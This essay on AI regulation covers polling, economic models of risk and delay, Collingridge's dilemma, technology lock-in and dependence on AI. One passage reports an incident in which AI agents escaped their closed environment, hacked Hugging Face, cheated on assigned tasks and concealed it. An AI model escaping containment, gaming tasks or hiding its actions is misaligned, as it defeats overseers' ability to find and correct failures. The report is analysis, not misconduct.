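Most Americans also want more rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent favoured more regulation in October and 12 percent favoured less. Majorities of Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) wanted more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing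 too fast, 8 percent too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. But *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll in which only half of voters called the pace too fast, so the size of the majority depends on who is polled and how the question is asked.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* finds that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet in another September poll, about two thirds of respondents saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

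People who want "more regulation" may not want the same regulation. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), said his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A limit on training compute would do little to protect his job if today's models can already drive. In the poll reported in that article, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but about half said the same of promoting innovation. A politician can please voters who want both by promising both, until a particular law forces a choice between them.

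Politicians also have little to gain from leading on the issue. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither party. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though they rank it below inflation and the economy.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

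The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules imposed early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be useless or harmful, but governments that wait for proof may get it too late to prevent the damage.

Suppose a government must choose between imposing a strict rule now and waiting for evidence about a danger that has a 20 percent chance of being real. A disaster would cause a loss of 100, and the rule causes a loss of 10. If the government acts now, it bears the loss of 10 whether or not the danger is real. If it waits, it loses nothing if the danger is imaginary, 10 if the danger is real and the evidence arrives in time, and 100 if the danger is real and the evidence doesn't arrive in time. Suppose also that a later rule always works, because its writers know more, while an early rule may not.

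| How often evidence of a real danger arrives in time | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now if the early rule always works | Average cost of acting now if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Half the time | 11 | 10 | 20 |
| Never | 20 | 10 | 20 |

People who all put the danger at 20 percent can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Those who expect plenty of warning should wait, while those who expect none should act now if they trust the early rule. If the rule is no better than a coin toss, acting early never beats waiting, even when no warning will come. So even if everyone were persuaded that AI is dangerous, they could still disagree about how much warning they will get and how good the rules would be.

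In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that he and others failed to persuade policymakers in earlier years because they were asking officials to act on the steady rise in AI's capability as computing power grows, while officials judged AI by what it could do at the time. Congress can also take several years to legislate, and in that time, he writes, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

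At the time, he asked for transparency laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. In the table's terms, such laws impose little burden and make it more likely that evidence arrives in time. By June 2026 he considered the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable" and wanted binding rules modelled on aviation safety. He still thought it too early to treat AI like weapons-grade nuclear material, though he warned that this might become appropriate fairly soon. In September he called for slowing frontier AI development. He is among the people most inclined to trust the trend, yet he has repeatedly had to strengthen his proposals as the evidence grew.

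Opponents of acting on AI forecasts can point out that the forecasts are unreliable. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. These are almost the same event, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. For tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away when researchers were asked how likely the event was by given years, but 17 years away when they were asked which year matched a given probability. A law based on such forecasts would depend partly on how the survey questions were asked. Laws are also harder to correct than a company's voluntary policy, so a mistaken law may last.

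However, the errors don't all favour waiting. In spring 2026 Forecasting Research asked its panel to predict the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. AI Impacts also argues, in defence of asking researchers to guess, that a government that leaves a technology alone is relying on a forecast too, even if it doesn't state one. Unreliable forecasts are a good reason to avoid rules that would be sensible only if one particular prediction came true, but a weaker reason to reject cheap measures, such as incident reports, that would be useful on almost any timeline.

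### Whether a warning brings agreement

An accident might persuade people that control is needed, which forecasts could not do. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI escaped the closed environment they were working in and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. They were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated and published a report.

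Researchers alarmed about AI differed somewhat about how near the danger was. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing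 control irreversibly "in the very near term".

Within days, the heads of the leading American AI companies were calling for slower progress. Connor Martin, a national security specialist interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the change in the debate to the Hugging Face hack, an Anthropic report on users who sought help with research relevant to bioweapons, and the growing number of people who had seen for themselves what AI can do.

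The warnings seem to have changed what prominent people said more than what the public wanted. Support for regulation rose only six points between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Navigator Research. Most of the public had already wanted restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 percent of respondents in 2023 supported a six-month pause, and 64 percent of Americans in 2025 opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. President Trump, who has more influence over policy than polls do, opposed slowing AI because he feared that China would gain an advantage. He could hold this view even if he thought AI was dangerous, as long as he believed an American slowdown would make things worse.

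Some people could reasonably see the hack as minor. The agents were cheating on a task, not trying to seize power, and people often break into companies' computers. Investigators also found out what happened and told the public, which is how supporters of "AI as normal technology" expect society to learn from small failures. The concealment is harder to dismiss, because overseers can correct only the failures they discover. Still, people can use the same facts to argue for better security or for halting AI development, depending on what they already believed about AI.

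Others distrust the people raising the alarm. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has built and researched AI, traces the headlines to ideologies within the technology industry. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end civilisation is also advertising how powerful it is, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. But raising the alarm also harmed those who did so. Coxon gave up his job, AI shares fell in the week after the companies' statements, and OpenAI's chief executive said that safety concerns would delay its stock market listing. A warning can also be true even if it is self-interested. The suspicion matters because it gives people who already doubted the danger a reason to discount testimony from those who work closest to it.

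Governments and companies have so far agreed on little that would limit AI. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company can accept such terms whether it expects AI to cause a catastrophe or only occasional embarrassing faults, which helps to explain why rivals could agree on them.

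Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is fast for diplomacy, but even if negotiators met the deadline, the models they had in mind at the start could be several generations old by then.

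## The benefits of AI and the cost of delay

Someone can believe every warning about AI and still not want to give it up. An accountant who uses a model to finish a report gets her afternoon back today, a benefit that is certain and hers alone. Any danger she adds comes later, if at all, and she shares it with everyone else. A government that limits AI therefore takes a definite benefit from voters in return for safety they may never notice, because they wouldn't see a catastrophe that the limits prevented.

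### Measured gains and promised gains

In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported that 800 million people used it every week. In a McKinsey survey published the next month, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 percent reported any effect on overall profits.

Researchers have measured real but uneven gains from AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. Beginners gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster and did slightly worse work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had sped them up. METR tried again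 with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that the results suggested a speed-up, but it considered them unreliable, partly because programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

In medicine, some of the best evidence of AI's benefits comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. The final results, from January 2026, showed that women screened with AI were no more likely to develop a cancer between screenings than women screened without it.

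The promised gains are far larger. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He may be right, but this is a forecast, and he runs a company that sells AI.

Under a limit on training new models, accountants and radiologists could still use today's models. The benefits lost by slowing frontier development would therefore be almost entirely promised ones, which are as hard to estimate as the risks.

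### How much risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year that people run it, but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He says these risk figures are "completely made up". Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

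*g* ≥ *δ* × *v*,

where *g* is the yearly growth, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. The risk then costs 1 percent of 6, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gained. If the risk were 2 percent, it would cost 12 percent, and people should switch the AI off at once.

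At a risk of 1 percent, people should run the AI for a while, then stop when *v* reaches 10. As they grow richer, *v* rises because another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth brings only limited satisfaction.

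| *γ* | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

People who agree exactly about AI's benefits and dangers could therefore disagree about whether to run it for 40 years or for less than three.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people first switch the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

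| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, longer lives justify much more risk than infinite wealth. People who already have plenty gain little from more money, whereas extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. If *γ* is 2, someone who accepted the 5 percent extinction risk given by the median researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey would be almost indifferent to an AI that brought only 10 percent growth, but strongly in favour of one that also doubled life expectancy. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends heavily on medical breakthroughs that nobody has yet seen.

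### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Jones considers whether to use AI and for how long. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly it should spread through an economy. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

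Going slowly helps because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose people initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and that it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. It is then best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add the others as the probability falls.

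In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster does yearly damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors using the new technology cannot give it up. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 percent a year to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. This result holds only if the damage is large. In sectors where the new technology would be worth using even after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

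Private firms adopt AI too fast because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax on AI use in each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms ignore, would correct the excessive speed. If that is impractical, the government could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small. Both policies require officials to know roughly where the worst damage would occur.

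The model also assumes that people learn about the harms as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) shows that if people learn mainly by using AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially when they can still reverse course. Narayanan and Kapoor's hopes for learning from small failures rest on a similar idea. Which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. Hospitals learned by using the sepsis tool how often it missed cases, but nobody should want to find out through use whether a model can help people make a biological weapon.

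### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for his warnings about human extinction, but he also thinks that delaying AI does serious harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Superintelligence might be able to cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

Suppose, very generously to AI, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it was launched, while an unsafe one would kill all 8.2 billion people. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million deaths, or 0.76 percent of the population. Each percentage point of risk that the delay removes would save 82 million lives on average.

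| Risk if launched now | Risk after a year of safety work | Lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 164 million | 62 million | wait |
| 20% | 19.6% | 33 million | 62 million | launch |
| 5% | 4% | 82 million | 62 million | wait |
| 5% | 4.5% | 41 million | 62 million | launch |

(These figures slightly overstate the cost of waiting, because some of the 62 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

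Waiting a year is the better choice if that year's work reduces the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Waiting can therefore be right when the total risk is 5 percent and wrong when it is 20 percent. If new treatments took years to reach patients, so that the first year of superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, waiting would mean 6 million more deaths and would be the better choice in all four rows.

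In his own calculations, Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because with it they would keep the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any adjustment for quality of life or for people's preference for benefits that come sooner.

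| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If the risk falls by 10 percent each year, a 20 percent risk drops to 18 percent after one year. Long waits are best when safety research makes steady but moderate progress. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research will soon be finished.

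These waits are probably too short, even within Bostrom's framework. In the model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year and an average of 40 years left, so that chance must be one in 40, or 2.5 percent. The true figure is about 0.76 percent, because most people alive today are far from old age. The model therefore overestimates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. With the lower death rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly a decade.

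Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when a regulator has to write rules without knowing this. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by at most a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, an AI company must make its final model about 57 times safer. This takes at least 17 of the 30 months it has, even if it devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research is little more than half as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both of the regulator's goals.

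In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. One policy that begins with safety research reduces this to 8 percent, even if that research is much less productive than assumed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI over five years. But they lose all of the value from the first two years, and a government facing an election may care more about that.

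Bostrom and Amodei agree that a delay achieves more when it comes late. Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI. He believes today's models are worth studying, so he now expects extra time to help. Bostrom would move quickly until someone can build superintelligence and then pause briefly to test it before launch. His plan requires a developer to recognise that moment and hold back when the reward for going ahead is greatest.

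A pause can also backfire. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. It could shift development to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly once it ends. Bostrom also fears that a temporary halt might become permanent.

### Whose lives count

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For humanity as a whole, a delay only postpones AI's benefits, while a catastrophe would end them for good. This is the usual reply to those who want to hurry for the sake of such patients, but a patient who dies during the delay never gets the benefit.

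Bostrom weighs the benefits and risks of superintelligence only for people who are alive now. He compares humanity to someone with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. By this measure, if the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, raising people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 would justify a risk of up to 97 percent that everyone dies. Even 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33 percent.

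The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Jones's model has a similar weakness. It treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree.

Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for waiting, since extinction would prevent all their lives too. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. But the effect also depends on what AI would do for those generations. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a *γ* of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the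 acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because everyone born later would live longer too.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and relies on calculations about well-being instead of what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also worries that policymakers will treat Bostrom's paper as advice. In the comments on that paper, Bostrom told other critics that he wouldn't endorse its point of view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. One commenter defended the focus on living people, arguing that voters and governments give little weight to the distant future and that people are having fewer children.

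People alive today differ in how much they stand to gain from building AI quickly. The old and the seriously ill may not survive a delay, and people who are poor or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain from gambling on AI. Jones finds that people in the poorest countries have more reason to take that gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Most of the people deciding how fast to build AI, however, are healthy and rich.

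Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. That would give people in poor countries far more say than they have now. It would do less for people who are dying, because those with time to wait could easily outvote them.

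## How adoption turns into dependence

Whether people consent to AI may depend on when they are asked. A clerk who has never used it can easily refuse it, but she has little idea what it would do to her office. Ten years later she may know its faults well, but by then her employer may have nobody left who remembers how to work without it. The British researcher David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

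### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that, by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

An entrenched technology is hard to change because other technologies, habits and institutions have adapted to it and would have to change too. In a town that grew up around the car, few people can reach the shops and schools on foot, so banning cars would mean rebuilding much of the town.

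Forecasts can also entrench a technology. Planners who fear blackouts assume that demand for electricity will grow quickly, and they build enough large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more, so the high forecast comes true. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

Since nobody can foresee most harms, he advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply after they discover a mistake. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, with low fixed costs and several options kept open. He also wanted the people affected by a decision to help make it, because he found experts too optimistic about projects that governments and large firms hired them to assess.

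Flexibility costs money. Suppose a region can build one large power station for $5 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for $600 million each. If it needs all the power, the small stations cost $1 billion more. If demand turns out to be half the forecast, the region can stop after five and save $2 billion. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of demand falling that far short is above one in three.

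Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object that Collingridge was vague about when "early" ends and "late" begins, and that his criteria, taken seriously, might stop people from developing new technologies at all. They also doubt that early assessors are as ignorant as he supposed, because much modern research has a purpose that outsiders can judge before any consequences appear. AI companies, for instance, say openly that they want to automate AI research, so a government can judge that aim before an accident happens.

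Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted affected people to have influence but didn't explain how to identify them or how to make powerful interests listen. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that states make the dilemma worse for AI when they restrict trade and data in the name of national security, because regulators in different countries then learn less from one another.

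AI is flexible for many of its users, and a student can cancel a subscription in a minute. But it is inflexible for frontier developers, who need enormous data centres full of specialised chips. This makes their work resemble the large, capital-intensive projects that Collingridge thought hardest to correct.

### How a worse option can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled entrenchment mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He studied technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes the technology more valuable to the next. For example, makers learn from their customers' complaints, and more people learn to operate and repair the product.

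In the model, a user's benefit from a technology is a starting value plus an amount that grows with the number of earlier users of that technology. Suppose technology A gives a new user 10 points plus 0.1 for each earlier user of A, while technology B gives 4 points plus 0.3 for each earlier user of B. Users arrive one at a time, choose once, and take whichever gives them more at that moment.

| Earlier users, all on A | Next user's payoff from A | Next user's payoff from B | What B would pay if they had all chosen B |
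|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 34 |
| 200 | 30 | 4 | 64 |

The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever picks B. No user makes a bad choice, but the 200 users collect 3,990 points in total, when they could have collected 6,770 with B.

The cost of switching from A to B rises with each person who chooses A. At the start, a government that preferred B could pay the first 20 or so users a total of about 63 points to choose it, and later users would then choose B without payment. After 100 people have chosen A, the same policy would cost about 435 points. By then, switching may no longer be worthwhile even for the users as a group. If another 100 users are still to come, they would get a total of 2,495 points by staying with A and 1,885 by switching to B. B gives the higher total only if more than 161 users are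 still to come.

When users have different preferences, chance can decide which technology wins. In a simple example, half of users would get 3.5 points more from A if both technologies were equally popular, the other half would get 3.5 more from B, and each earlier user of a technology adds one point to its value. Once A is four users ahead, every later user chooses A, even those who naturally prefer B. If users of the two types arrive in random order, one technology reaches that lead after 16 users on average. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the lead at which the market locks in as the natural preference divided by the value of one more user, so the lead needed shrinks as popularity matters more.

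Once a market has locked in, a small tax or subsidy has no effect, but a large one can swing the whole market and drive out the winning technology, as Arthur (1983) noted in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. His examples of lock-in include the narrow gauge of British railways and the QWERTY keyboard, whose inventor arranged the letters to stop the typing bars from jamming.

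The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often make such mistakes. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* they point out that users who know the payoffs and expect many others to follow would choose B from the start. An owner of B could also pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones. They dispute the keyboard story and reject the popular belief that VHS video recorders defeated a better product, Sony's Betamax. The two were technically very similar, but VHS cassettes held more tape. When RCA began selling its four-hour VHS machine in America in 1977, Betamax had a two-year start but could record for only two hours. VHS overtook it within months, so an early lead didn't protect a product with a drawback that customers cared about.

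Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish choices that people regret only in hindsight from choices they could have known were wrong at the time. Collingridge's dilemma mostly produces the first kind, since the harms were unknown when people chose. Economists who want to know whether markets are efficient can take some comfort in that, but it is less reassuring to a society stuck with the harm.

Their remedy also works less well for safety than for convenience. Suppose A and B are two ways of building AI, and B is easier to inspect but less capable at first. An investor can profit from B's later usefulness by charging for it. But if B's main advantage is a lower risk of catastrophe, people can benefit from that without buying B, so the investor can't recover the cost of B's slow start from them.

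### Work that comes to rely on AI

A company that gives its staff a chatbot can later take it away, but doing so becomes harder once the company has dismissed the people who used to do the work or built other software on top of the model.

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block rose at the same time. Some people had quickly come to rely on ChatGPT, but they also found ways to cope within days of losing it.

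The most detailed recent evidence concerns American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, released the results of an investigation in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Airbnb told them that its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of its models also summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. At two minutes per summary, this work would occupy more than 1,000 full-time employees, though Airbnb would probably order far fewer summaries if it had to pay people to write them.

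The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026, foreword).

It is less clear how well the comparison fits. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, relays a warning that removing the Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the foreword uses that language to describe the pattern set by earlier foreign technology, and the chairmen write there that replacing AI models "can take months of work". DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, which is inconvenient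 but manageable for a company of its size. It said it could switch away from most of the others.

The chairmen are more convincing when they say the models are hard to find. A company can rename an open-weight model and build it into another product, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from. The companies' financial records are little help, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. A government that wanted to remove a dangerous open-weight model would face the same difficulty, wherever the model was developed.

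Chinese developers, with state support, are selling at a heavy loss, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect from a technology's owner trying to win early users. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running its copy, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version.

Garbarino and Moolenaar want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American models that companies can download instead. This would reduce American business's dependence on China but not its dependence on AI. In Arthur's terms, a user can easily replace one AI model with another when both fit the same software and working habits. Going back to working without AI is a much larger change.

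### Money that depends on further progress

AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American output in 2027, according to a projection cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. That is roughly $800 billion in an economy of more than $30 trillion. Much of this money goes into data centres and chips whose owners expect AI to keep improving.

A limit on AI costs investors more once they have spent their money. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion and expects to earn $15 billion from it, of which $10 billion depends on better models than today's. If a government limits new models before construction starts, the company cancels the project and loses the expected $5 billion profit. If the limit comes after construction, the company's earnings fall from $15 billion to $5 billion, so it loses $10 billion. It then has twice as much reason to fight the limit, although the danger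 and the rule are the same.

Lenders, builders, chip makers and electricity suppliers also have money tied up in the expectation of rapid AI progress, so they would share the losses if it slowed. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. A pension fund that buys those shares gives its members a stake in rapid progress, whether or not they want one. Connor Martin, whom the Council interviewed, expects that any decision by these companies that hurt their business would affect the whole American economy.

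Data centres may also produce a hedging circle like the one Collingridge saw in electricity. Companies that fear running short of computing power build more than they need now. They then cut prices or add AI to more products to use the spare capacity, and customers arrange their work around the supply. However, data centres would keep some of their value if training stopped, because running existing models also takes a lot of computing power.

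Some of the money goes into politics. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, ahead of the 2026 congressional elections. It opposes state laws it considers a burden on AI. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is divided, but the two sums against regulation total more than nine times the one in favour.

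These amounts are tiny compared with the investment they protect. The $190 million from Leading the Future and Meta equals about two hours of investment at $800 billion a year. Companies could easily spend far more if they thought a serious limit was likely. Money doesn't guarantee results, though, and most Americans still wanted more regulation of AI after these campaigns had begun.

Another reason Barnett expects company influence to grow is that the people who lead AI companies tend to be those who believe most strongly in the benefits of advanced AI, and they stand to gain enormously from building it. They could also use their own systems to persuade the public. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked critics.

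### When governments lose the option to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* considers the possibility that governments will decide to restrain AI later and find that they no longer can. Barnett assumes a regime that caps training compute and inspects data centres. He sorts 15 developments that would weaken it into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
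|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
| Limits on training compute | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including more computing during use | Training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases its weights, or releases one that runs by itself | | |
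| Politics | | Public dependence and support; a changed balance of power | Company influence; states refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

The reversible items mostly depend on decisions that people can take back. A government that refuses foreign inspectors this year can admit them next year, but it can't make researchers forget an efficient algorithm. The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and he may be too hopeful in rating company influence as reversible. He rates public dependence as difficult to reverse, and he thinks that dependence and company influence make each other worse. If so, a government couldn't easily reduce the companies' influence while the public relied on their products.

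Barnett finds no visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous progress by itself. The answers also depend on one another. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, and a country has lost track of 1,000. Those chips pose little threat at first, but if algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, they will be enough to train the model after two years. The government will then have lost control even though nobody bought or hid another chip.

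He therefore wants governments to act before they are sure they need to. They would track AI chips, steer small customers towards renting computing power in large data centres, keep chip production in few places and develop ways to monitor how people use the chips. None of this would halt AI development, and he expects the costs today to be fairly small.

Barnett's advice conflicts with Collingridge's. Collingridge liked small, scattered units because a mistake in one does limited damage, while Barnett wants to keep chips concentrated because inspectors can watch a few large sites. Who is right depends on how far the harm can spread. If a bad AI tool harms only the hospital that bought it, a variety of small suppliers is safer. If a single model could cause a global catastrophe, every additional place where someone could build it adds to the danger.

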